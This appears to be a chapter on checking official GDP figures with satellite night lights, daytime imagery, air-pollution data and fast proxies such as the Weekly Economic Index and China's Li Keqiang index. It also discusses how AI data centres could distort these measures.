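Satellites provide a check on GDP that no finance ministry controls, usually by measuring the light that towns give off at night. Richer people tend to use more light, so a country that reports fast growth but stays dark may be publishing wrong figures. In the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Understanding Economic Growth* (2014), the researcher Jeff Tsao estimates that the world has spent about 0.72 percent of its GDP on light for 300 years. As lamps became more efficient, people bought more light instead of saving the money.

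### What the sensors record

Most of the research uses images from an American military weather programme, the Defense Meteorological Satellite Program (DMSP). The Air Force designed the sensors to detect clouds by moonlight, but they also pick up city lights. *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space* (Henderson, Storeygard and Weil, 2012) describes how the data are made. Each satellite passes over every place on Earth once a night between 8:30 and 10 pm. Government scientists discard nights with cloud, bright moonlight, auroras or forest fires and average the rest, usually about 39 nights a year. This produces a grid in which each cell covers a little under a square kilometre at the equator and has a brightness value from 0 to 63.

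A city centre that has reached 63, the top of the scale, can't get any brighter in the data. This affects only 0.1 percent of cells worldwide, but 1.6 percent in the Netherlands. At the other extreme, more than 99 percent of cells in Mozambique and Madagascar show no light at all. The sensor's sensitivity also changes over time, and the data don't include the sensitivity setting, so a whole country can seem to brighten when nothing has changed on the ground. Researchers partly solve this by comparing countries within the same year. Blur, which spreads a city's light several kilometres into dark countryside, is harder to remove.

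Some of the light has little to do with people. Oil companies burn off unwanted gas, and these flares produce about 3 percent of the light from land worldwide but 31 percent in sub-Saharan Africa, mostly in Nigeria.

In 2011 NASA launched the Visible Infrared Imaging Radiometer Suite (VIIRS), a sensor that takes sharper pictures, calibrates itself in orbit and doesn't saturate in city centres. But it passes over at about 1:30 am, when many shops and offices have turned off their lights. It also can't detect blue light, so a city can look dimmer after replacing orange sodium street lamps with white LEDs, as Milan did.

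The economist John Gibson and his co-authors have criticised other economists for still using the older DMSP data. In a 2021 comparison covering Indonesia, China and South Africa, they found that DMSP lights were a poor guide to GDP outside cities. Within cities, their relationship with GDP was twice as noisy as that of VIIRS lights. Another of Gibson's studies, on American counties, found that VIIRS lights were much better at showing which counties had large economies than how a county's GDP changed over time, which is a serious weakness when using them to check growth.

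### Two noisy readings of the same growth

Night-time brightness clearly responds to large economic changes. Between 1992 and 2008, South Korea's real GDP rose by 119 percent and its average brightness by 72 percent, while North Korea became 7 percent dimmer. The town of Ilakaka in Madagascar was dark until prospectors found sapphires nearby in 1998, then grew brighter for five years. Downturns show up less strongly. Indonesia's GDP fell by 13 percent in the crisis of 1998 but its brightness fell by only 6 percent, perhaps because people don't remove lamps once they are installed.

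To turn brightness into an estimate of growth, Henderson and colleagues treat official GDP and lights as two imperfect measurements of the same thing:

z = y + e₁ and x = βy + e₂

Here y is true growth, z is officially measured growth, and x is the growth of light. The coefficient β is the percentage by which light increases when true output rises by 1 percent, and e₁ and e₂ are errors. The important assumption is that the two errors are unrelated. This is reasonable because a statistician's mistake about inflation in Burundi doesn't affect how much light a satellite measures.

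"Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space" estimates how much GDP growth to expect from a given increase in night-time light. Across 188 countries, 1 percent more light was associated with about 0.28 percent more GDP. The figure was 0.32 percent in a comparison of 1992–93 with 2005–06, which measures long-run growth.

Researchers calibrate lights against the same GDP figures that the lights are supposed to check. Random errors in those figures don't bias the estimate, because they make official growth too high in some countries and too low in others. But systematic exaggeration would carry over into the estimate. If every government overstated growth by a third, the estimate from lights would also be a third too high.

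The last step is to average the two measurements:

best estimate = λ × official growth + (1 − λ) × growth predicted from lights

λ should be smaller when the official figures are noisier. The data alone can't determine λ, because they provide only three statistics for inferring four unknown quantities (β, the variation in true growth, and the size of each error). Henderson and colleagues therefore have to assume how much of the variation in official growth is real in countries with good statistics. They apply the method to 113 low- and middle-income countries, 30 of which have very poor statistics by the World Bank's ratings.

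| Assumed share of variation that is real, good statistics | Weight on lights, good statistics | Weight on lights, very poor statistics |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 44% |
| 90% | 15% | 52% |
| 80% | 29% | 59% |
| 70% | 42% | 67% |
| 60% | 55% | 74% |

Henderson and colleagues use the 90 percent row. Based on their figures, official growth rates in the 30 countries are then typically off by about 1.5 percentage points a year over the 13 years, and predictions from lights by about 1.4 points. Because these errors are similar, each measurement gets about half the weight, and averaging the two reduces the typical error to about 1 point.

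| Growth per year, 1992–93 to 2005–06 | Official | Predicted from lights | Best estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myanmar | 10.0% | 3.3% | 6.5% |
| Angola | 7.0% | 3.9% | 5.4% |
| Vietnam | 7.6% | 5.8% | 6.7% |
| The Gambia | 3.8% | 3.7% | 3.8% |
| Democratic Republic of Congo | −0.5% | 3.1% | 1.3% |
| Burundi | −0.7% | 2.9% | 1.1% |

The largest corrections are plausible. Myanmar's military government had reason to exaggerate, and Burundi had a civil war, during which compiling GDP was presumably not a priority. But even the largest correction is only about 3.5 percentage points a year. If a government reported 30 percent growth when the true rate was 5 percent, the discrepancy would be obvious from the night lights, but an error of half a percentage point would not.

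Satellites also record lights in places that have no GDP data. Electricity use predicted GDP about as well as lights did, but only 16 of the 30 countries had electricity figures, and hardly any country publishes them by town. Henderson and colleagues used lights to compare parts of Africa without GDP data, and estimated that inland areas had outgrown the coast by about 4 percent over 15 years.

In *Using luminosity data as a proxy for economic statistics*, Chen and Nordhaus (2011) graded countries' statistics from A to E and found that lights added very little for grades A and B, because errors in the light data were much larger than errors in GDP. Lights were likely to help only for grades D and E, which include countries at war or without a reliable census. Even for those grades, they gave lights less weight than Henderson and colleagues did. According to NSF's *Nighttime Lights Clarify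 Economic Activity*, Nordhaus, whose tests for a singularity use ordinary economic data, was surprised that lights helped so little in Africa, which he called "very 'dark' in the lights data".

Night lights therefore can't do much to correct American GDP figures, which may be missing a fraction of a percentage point because of Nvidia's chip designs. They are more useful where a government has reason to misreport its GDP.

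### Do autocracies exaggerate?

The Soviet government executed the officials in charge of its 1937 census because it disliked the results, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of research on dictators' GDP figures. Statisticians in an autocracy may have good reason to report what their rulers want. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, Martinez (2022) used night lights to estimate how much autocracies overstate GDP growth.

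Martinez compared 184 countries between 1992 and 2013, using Freedom House's ratings of political and civil rights to measure how authoritarian each one was. For the same increase in light, reported GDP rose more in authoritarian countries than in others. If all governments reported honestly, the increase in GDP should on average be the same under any regime. Martinez concluded that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 percent, so that true growth of 2 percent is reported as 2.7 percent. Over the 21 years of his study, that gap would leave reported GDP about 15 percent too high.

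*Reconsidering Regime Type and Growth*, an earlier paper by Magee and Doces, used night lights to estimate that dictatorships overstate growth by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points a year. The two results are compatible, because overstating true growth of 2 to 4 percent by 35 percent adds 0.7 to 1.4 points.

Autocracies might really produce more GDP per unit of light, for example if they export more oil or ration electricity to households. Most rich countries are democracies, and Henderson and colleagues found signs that light predicts less GDP growth in rich countries, perhaps because their cities already saturate the sensor. This difference could look like dishonesty in poorer autocracies. Martinez found that differences in economic structure, statistical capacity, urbanisation and electrification didn't explain the gap, but he can't rule out every difference between regimes.

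The timing of the gap is harder to explain without exaggeration. In an early version of the paper, first written in 2017, Martinez found that the gap was larger in years of low growth, before elections, and after a country became too rich to qualify for certain foreign aid. A government has more reason to exaggerate at these times (once it has lost the aid, for example, it no longer gains by looking poor), but there is no obvious reason for the relationship between lighting and output to change. The estimate is an average across many regimes, so it can't establish that any particular government is lying.

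### Using lights to choose between other measures

Night lights can also help show which of two conflicting economic measures is more accurate. In many poor countries, household surveys show much slower growth in living standards than GDP does. Maxim Pinkovskiy and Xavier Sala-i-Martin (2016) compared both with night lights. If errors in the lights are unrelated to errors in either measure, the measure that follows the lights more closely should contain less noise. GDP per person followed the lights much more closely than the surveys did. In their best combined estimate of income, GDP got nearly all the weight, and they usually couldn't reject a weight of zero for the surveys. They took this as support for estimates of world poverty based on the national accounts.

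The result depends on what one wants to measure. Factories, ports and government offices give off light, and GDP includes their output, but household surveys cover only what families earn or spend. If growth went mainly to a few factory owners, lights might well match GDP while surveys correctly showed that most families were no better off. This could happen in an economy where machines did most of the work.

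### Daytime images and air pollution

Daytime images show more of the physical economy than night-time images do, including roofs, roads, fields and building sites. In 2016 Neal Jean and colleagues trained a neural network to predict how bright a place is at night from daytime images. The network learned to recognise features such as roads and towns, which the researchers then used to predict household spending in surveys from five African countries. They started with brightness because there are millions of satellite images but few villages with survey data. The predictions explained up to 75 percent of the variation in living standards between places.

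Daytime images, like night lights, are better at predicting differences between places than changes over time. Arman Khachiyan and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network on daytime images of the United States. It explained 85 to 91 percent of the variation in income and population between small areas, but only 32 to 46 percent of the variation in how these changed over a decade. That was still three to four times as much as night lights explained.

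In *Local GDP Estimates Around the World* (2025), Esteban Rossi-Hansberg and Jialing Zhang use machine learning to map output within countries from lights, population, land use and emissions. Such maps help show where growth takes place, but they aren't an independent check on a country's total GDP because official GDP is one of their inputs.

Satellites can also measure nitrogen dioxide, which engines, furnaces and power stations emit when they burn fuel. The gas can therefore reveal traffic and industry during the day. *Predicting economic activity using atmospheric nitrogen dioxide (NO2) satellite data* tests this method on local economic indicators in Japan, where good official statistics make night lights less informative. But a factory that ran on solar power would emit almost no nitrogen dioxide, however much it produced.

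### Estimating a data centre's power from above

Satellite images are more useful for measuring the AI build-out when analysts look for particular equipment. Almost all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, and the cooling equipment usually stands on the roof or beside the building. Epoch AI counts the cooling units in satellite images and measures their fans to estimate how much heat a site can remove, and therefore how much power its computers can use. It also consults permits for buildings and backup generators, and company statements. Its figures for the largest sites appear in the chapter on computing power.

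Suppose an image shows 120 cooling units that can each remove 2 megawatts of heat. If 20 of them are spares, the computers can use up to 200 megawatts. The cooling system and other equipment might need another 40 megawatts, which brings the site's total to 240. Images taken on different dates also show when each building got its roof and cooling units, so analysts can estimate when new capacity came into use.

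Epoch warns that the true cooling capacity can be anywhere from half to twice its estimate, which would mean 120 to 480 megawatts for the site in the example. Permits can narrow the range, but operators rarely publish their metered electricity use, so outsiders have had few chances to test the estimates properly. The uncertainty matters less for measuring growth than for measuring any one site. The power of the largest data centre has been doubling about every ten months, so a twofold error equals only about ten months of growth.

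Estimating computing from power adds another error, because satellite images don't show which chips are inside. Cooling equipment also shows only how much power a site could use, since a half-empty building may have all its fans in place.

Thermal cameras can help with that last problem. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an American legal advocacy group, had a plane take thermal images of xAI's first Colossus data centre in Memphis. The images showed 33 gas turbines giving off heat, which contradicted the city mayor's statement that only 15 were running. They didn't show how much electricity each turbine produced.

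### Would an economy of machines light up?

Night lights would probably be a poor measure of growth driven by computing and automated factories. People use light to see, and the link between light and GDP comes from economies in which people did most of the work and nearly all of the spending. *Night-Time Light Data* (Mellander, Lobo and colleagues, 2015) compared lights with detailed records for Sweden and found that they were a fairly good guide to the density of people and businesses, but a weaker one to wages.

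Robots need much less light than people, or none. The Japanese company Fanuc has long run factory halls where robots build other robots for weeks with the lights off. A data centre is even less visible relative to its cost. A one-gigawatt site costs about $41 billion, by Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate, but may have little more outdoor lighting than a group of large warehouses. If robots and computers produced most of the growth, GDP could rise much faster than the amount of light visible at night. Anyone applying Martinez's test might wrongly conclude that the government was exaggerating GDP growth.

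The standard formula would understate explosive growth even if the old relationship between output and light held. With Henderson and colleagues' preferred β of 1.15, an economy growing by 30 percent a year should become about 35 percent brighter each year. But their long-run equation for poor and middle-income countries predicts only

0.028 + 0.327 × ln(1.35) ≈ 0.126

or about 13 percent growth a year. (The first term is the growth the equation predicts with no change in light.) The formula isn't faulty. In the countries used to fit it, much of the variation in brightness was noise, so the best prediction discounts unusually large increases. In an actual explosion, the discount would be a mistake.

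Lights could still show whether people were sharing in the growth. If output rose tenfold and ordinary families received much of it, they would presumably build bigger houses, go out more in the evening and light more streets. If a country reported a boom but its towns stayed dark, that would suggest either that the boom was false or that its benefits were going elsewhere, though the lights alone couldn't show which.

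Heat is a more promising signal of machine activity than artificial light, because machines give off heat even where nobody needs light to see. A one-gigawatt data centre on 4 square kilometres gives off 250 watts per square metre, slightly more than the Earth absorbs from the Sun on average. Some of that heat leaves in warm air or water vapour, so a thermal image won't capture all of it. Daytime images would also show new factories, mines and solar farms, whether or not people worked there. Analysts would need to count these directly or retrain their models, because a network trained to recognise prosperous towns can't identify a productive robot factory.

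## Fast proxies when GDP is late or unreliable

Satellite images work best for checking growth over several years. If growth suddenly accelerated, people would want to know within weeks, and GDP figures come out too slowly for that. Fast proxies such as electricity demand, rail freight and unemployment claims appear daily, weekly or monthly. Analysts also use them where they distrust the official figures, especially in China.

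### How late GDP arrives

BEA publishes its first estimate of American GDP about 30 days after a quarter ends and revises it in each of the next two months. It makes further revisions every September and larger ones about every five years. According to BEA, the annualised growth rate for a quarter changes by about 0.5 percentage points, up or down, between the first estimate and the second, and by about 1.2 points between the first and the latest.

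If growth jumped from 3 to 30 percent a year, revisions of that size would hardly matter, but the delay in publishing GDP would matter more. The first estimate appears about four months after the start of the quarter it describes. In that time, an economy growing by 30 percent a year becomes 9 percent larger, and one growing at the fast end of Binder's central estimate for an automated economy would double.

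Many countries and proxies measure output against its level a year earlier, which adds a further delay. If growth jumps from 3 to 30 percent a year on 1 January, output at the end of March is only 9 percent above its level a year before, because growth was 3 percent a year for nine of those twelve months.

The American government shutdown of 1 October to 12 November 2025 made the wait much longer. BEA had planned to publish third-quarter GDP on 30 October but published it on 23 December, 84 days after the quarter ended. Some figures will never exist, such as the official unemployment rate for October 2025, because nobody carried out the household survey that month.

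### How to build a weekly index

In 2020 the economists Daniel Lewis, Karel Mertens and James Stock created the Weekly Economic Index, which the New York Fed originally published and the Dallas Fed now does. It combines ten series: shop sales, consumer confidence, new and continuing claims for unemployment benefit, tax withheld from pay, temporary staffing, steel output, fuel sales, rail traffic and electricity output. Six come from companies and trade associations, so a government shutdown doesn't stop them.

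The calculation has four steps:

1. Compare each series with the same week a year earlier, which removes most seasonal swings.
2. Subtract the series' average growth and divide by its standard deviation, so that a volatile series such as steel doesn't swamp the others.
3. Add the ten together, using the weights that capture as much as possible of the movement they share. Statisticians call the result the first principal component, or common factor.
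4. Rescale the factor to match GDP growth over four quarters.

For the last step, suppose GDP growth has averaged 2 percent with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If the common factor is 1.5 standard deviations below its average, the index is 2 − 1.5 × 2, or −1 percent. If the index stayed there for a whole quarter, GDP in that quarter would probably be about 1 percent lower than a year earlier.

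Combining series into one index reduces false alarms. If a strike stops the railways for a week, rail traffic collapses, but the other nine series in a ten-series index barely move, so the index changes little.

### The collapse of 2020

The pandemic tested the index almost at once. It fell from just under 2 percent at the end of February 2020 to about −11 percent in late April. BEA's first estimate for the second quarter, published at the end of July, put GDP 9.5 percent below its level a year earlier. The index had therefore shown the collapse, and roughly its size, three months sooner. (Revisions have since reduced the fall in GDP to about 7.5 percent, so the April reading now looks somewhat too pessimistic.)

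Electricity data are faster still, because grid operators publish demand by the hour. The economist Steve Cicala used them to follow the lockdowns in Europe and the United States almost as they happened. The data showed the timing of the collapse more accurately than its size. He later found in *Powering Work from Home* that in the second quarter of 2020, American businesses used 12 percent less electricity and industry 14 percent less, but households used 10 percent more because people were at home. Total demand therefore fell by only 4 or 5 percent, roughly half as much as GDP.

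OECD economist Nicolas Woloszko built a GDP tracker by training a neural network to predict growth in 46 countries from how often people searched Google for topics such as unemployment benefits or mortgages. He then applied it to each week's searches, which gave an estimate about five days after the week ended. In simulated forecasts, its errors were on average 17 percent smaller than those of a model that used only past GDP growth. That improvement is modest, but a model based on past growth can't reflect a lockdown in the week it begins.

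### Li Keqiang's three numbers

China publishes its GDP figures quickly, but they may not be reliable. It released GDP for the second quarter of 2026 by 15 July, two weeks after the quarter ended.

In 2007 Li Keqiang, then Communist Party chief of Liaoning province and later China's premier, told the American ambassador that GDP figures were "man-made". He preferred to watch electricity consumption, rail freight and bank loans. He trusted rail freight because the railway charges by weight, and loans because regulators watch the banks. He said with a smile that all other figures were "for reference only". The remarks became public in 2010, when WikiLeaks released an American diplomatic cable, as Fortune (2015) recounts.

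*The Economist* turned the three numbers into an index the same year. The common version is essentially a plain average of their growth rates, according to *Alternative Indicators for Chinese Economic Activity Using Sparse PLS Regression* (2020), a New York Fed article.

In 2015 the index showed growth of only around 1 percent, while official GDP growth was about 7 percent. The index averaged a 0.5 percent rise in China's electricity use, a fall of about 12 percent in rail freight and a rise of about 14 percent in bank loans. Most analysts who thought the official figure too high still didn't believe the economy had nearly stopped growing. The consultancy Capital Economics, whose China Activity Proxy uses a similar but wider set of data, put growth at about 4.5 percent in the third quarter.

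Much of the gap came from the growth of services, from about 43 percent of Chinese GDP in 2007 to 52 percent by 2017. A software company or a hospital sends almost nothing by rail and uses much less electricity per yuan of output than a steelworks. The same GDP growth therefore needed less freight and power than before, so an index calibrated on the earlier economy understated growth.

Bank loans could also mislead after the 2008 financial crisis, because the government used lending to fight slowdowns, so credit could surge when the economy was weak.

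### Checking against other countries' exports

Economists at the San Francisco Fed assessed which Chinese indicators to trust by comparing them with trading partners' records of exports to China. Chinese factories and consumers buy more from abroad when business is good, and exporting countries such as Japan have no reason to misreport their sales to make China's economy look stronger.

Fernald, Malkin and Spiegel (2013), in *On the Reliability of Chinese Output Figures*, examined claims that China's slowdown in 2012 was worse than reported. Official growth had fallen from about 9¼ percent to a bit under 8. Using data up to the third quarter of 2009, they estimated how GDP had moved with Li's three indicators, with five others and with foreign trade records, then used those relationships to predict GDP through 2012. The predictions roughly matched the official figures. For the last quarter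 of 2012, both sets of Chinese indicators pointed to slightly faster growth than reported. But they noted that the test would not have detected exaggeration if China had always exaggerated by the same amount.

*Is China Fudging its Figures?* (Fernald, Hsu and Spiegel, 2015) tested all 1,023 possible combinations of ten indicators. For 2008 to 2014, the best combination was electricity, rail freight, raw materials and retail sales, which explained 88 percent of the variation in China's import growth. Li's index did little better than official GDP, because bank lending added mostly noise.

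Between 2000 and 2007, the winning combination explained only 13 percent of the variation and ranked 612th, so anyone picking the best indicators in 2007 would have picked a different set. The benchmark also measures services poorly, as Fernald and colleagues acknowledge, because countries import far more goods than services. The benchmark could therefore favour rail freight, for the same reason that Li's index went wrong.

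The next version, *Is China Fudging Its GDP Figures?* (Fernald, Hsu and Spiegel, 2019), tried 16,383 combinations of 14 indicators and this time found no clear break in 2008. In 94 percent of cases, an index with weights estimated on data since 2000 did better in later years than one with weights estimated on data since 2008. A shorter record is closer to the present economy, but it may contain too little data to estimate the weights well.

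*The China Cyclical Activity Tracker*, from the San Francisco Fed, still updates an index built from eight indicators: electricity, exports, industrial production, consumer expectations, fixed investment, new floor space, retail sales and rail freight. Compared with the index, official GDP growth was suspiciously smooth starting in 2013. The index measures whether growth is above or below its trend, but it can't show whether the trend itself is exaggerated. In June 2026 the latest reading was for the end of 2025, when growth was about half a standard deviation below trend. Official GDP for the first quarter of 2026 had been out for nearly two months by then, so the index is slower than official GDP.

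### How much does China overstate growth?

Researchers can use tax records to estimate the size of the exaggeration. *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (Hsieh, Song and colleagues, 2019) explains that local officials collect most of the data and win promotion by meeting growth targets, so the national statistics bureau corrects their figures. From the mid-2000s the provinces' GDPs added up to about 5 percent more than the national figure. The correction seems to have been about right until 2007 or 2008 but too small afterwards, because it did not grow as local exaggeration got worse.

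The evidence is value-added tax, which firms pay on the difference between their sales and their purchases. Local governments have little reason to report tax revenue they didn't collect, because doing so would lose them money. From 2010 to 2016, revenue from this tax on industry grew about 3.4 percentage points a year more slowly than official industrial output. Industry was about a third of GDP, so correcting industrial output lowers annual GDP growth by 1.1 points. Correcting wholesale and retail trade as well brings the total reduction to about 1.5 points, and correcting construction brings it to 1.8. By 2016, official real GDP was about 13 percent too high.

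The method assumes that tax revenue stays proportional to output, which might not hold if tax rules or enforcement change. Revisions in two provinces partly support its estimates. Liaoning, whose figures Li had distrusted, and Inner Mongolia later admitted exaggerating their data. Their new GDP figures were about 22 and 11 percent lower, respectively, than the previous year's. Hsieh and colleagues had estimated overstatements of 9 and 15 percent, so they were right that both provinces had overstated GDP but well off on by how much.

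They also tried a conventional proxy, built from night lights, electricity, rail freight, trade and national taxes. They fitted it to provincial data from before 2008 and used it to predict later growth. The version fitted to industrial output alone put GDP growth in 2014 to 2016 about 0.5 to 2.2 percentage points below the official rate. The version fitted to total GDP put growth in 2015 more than 5 points below the official rate. They don't believe the larger figure, because the model couldn't account for the growth of services.

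More recent estimates still disagree. *Is China Really Growing at 5 Percent?* (Barcelona, Cascaldi-Garcia and colleagues, 2025) found that official growth had closely matched the paper's index since 2020, with both near 5 percent, because strong exports and factory output had made up for the collapse in property. In 2014 and 2015, the index fell by 5 points and then recovered, while official growth barely changed. But the index takes its long-run trend from official GDP and uses other indicators only for the swings around it, so it can't detect steady exaggeration either.

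Econbrowser's *Official GDP vs. Alternatives* (2026) reports that BOFIT, a research institute at the Bank of Finland, put China's 2025 growth about one percentage point below the official 5.0 percent. *China's Economy*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, puts growth below 3 percent for the year and at around 1 percent towards its end.

| Period | Official growth | Alternative estimate | Who |
|---|---|---|---|
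| 2010–2016, before inflation adjustment | 11.5% a year | 9.7% a year | Hsieh and colleagues |
| Third quarter of 2015 | 6.9% | about 4.5% | Capital Economics |
| Late 2024 | about 5% | about 5% | Barcelona and colleagues |
| 2025 | 5.0% | about 4% | BOFIT |
| 2025 | 5.0% | below 3% | Rhodium Group |

In May 2026 the proxy showed growth of around 3 percent, according to Capital Economics' *China Activity Monitor*. Official growth then slowed more than expected in the second quarter, which brought it closer to the proxy, according to Capital Economics' *China Rapid Response*. Estimates that differ by 2 percentage points can't reliably show whether China is growing by 3 or 5 percent, but they would be accurate enough to detect growth of 30 percent if the proxies still worked in such an economy.

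### When the old relationship breaks

Every proxy here depends on a relationship estimated from the past. Suppose that the elasticity of electricity use with respect to GDP used to be β and is now β′. An analyst who still divides by β will estimate growth as

estimated growth = true growth × β′ / β

If β′ is twice β, the estimate is twice the true rate. The electricity data alone cannot reveal this error, and checking the estimate against GDP means waiting for the GDP figures, a delay the proxy was meant to avoid.

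Data centres could cause this error. A hypothetical country uses 100 units of electricity a year, 5 of them in data centres, which produce 1 percent of its GDP. Its GDP and electricity use have always grown at the same rate, so analysts estimate GDP growth from growth in electricity use. The data centres' electricity use and output then start doubling every year, while all other electricity use and output stay flat.

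| Year | Data centres' electricity | All electricity | Growth estimated from electricity | True GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 100 | – | – |
| 1 | 10 | 105 | 5% | 1% |
| 2 | 20 | 115 | 10% | 2% |
| 3 | 40 | 135 | 17% | 4% |
| 4 | 80 | 175 | 30% | 7% |

By the fourth year the naive proxy indicates explosive growth, although GDP is growing by only about 7 percent and 99 percent of the original economy hasn't grown. If computing also got cheaper each year, true growth would be even lower. Subtracting the data centres' electricity use leaves a flat total, so the proxy would show zero growth every year and miss the growth that did occur.

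A combined index such as the Weekly Economic Index is less prone to this false alarm, because a surge in electricity use alone barely moves it. For the same reason, it could miss a real boom that began in a few industries. Four of its ten series depend on employment or pay: two kinds of unemployment benefit claims, tax withheld from pay, and temporary staffing. If machines replaced workers quickly, claims would rise and the other two would probably fall, as in a recession, even while output soared. The index is also scaled to years when US growth rarely went much above 4 percent, and nobody knows whether that scale would hold at 30 percent.

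Foreign trade may already be less useful as a check on China's GDP figures. The San Francisco Fed warns that its import benchmark has probably been less informative since about 2018, when trade disputes began to disrupt it. In June 2026 the value of China's trade jumped, which Capital Economics attributed mainly to the AI boom pushing up semiconductor prices. An index that used trade values without adjusting for those price rises would have overstated the growth in activity.

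### Fast series for AI

Some newer series track AI directly. In 2025 the company Silicon Data began publishing a daily index of H100 chip rental prices. Zhu's index of AI model prices, which runs to July 2026, and the Stanford tracker launched in June are both monthly.

H100 rental prices need no adjustment for quality because they cover the same chip every day, but they are hard to interpret. A fall may mean that customers want less computing, that suppliers have installed more of it, or that a better chip has made the H100 less attractive. Only the first would suggest that the boom was ending. A rise could come from growing demand or from a shortage of new chips. An analyst would also need figures for the number of chips in use, which come out more slowly.

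None of these series yet covers a recession or a clear acceleration in GDP. The Weekly Economic Index's designers had data from the 2008 recession when they chose its weights. AI prices have no comparable episode, so any formula for estimating GDP growth from them would be largely guesswork.
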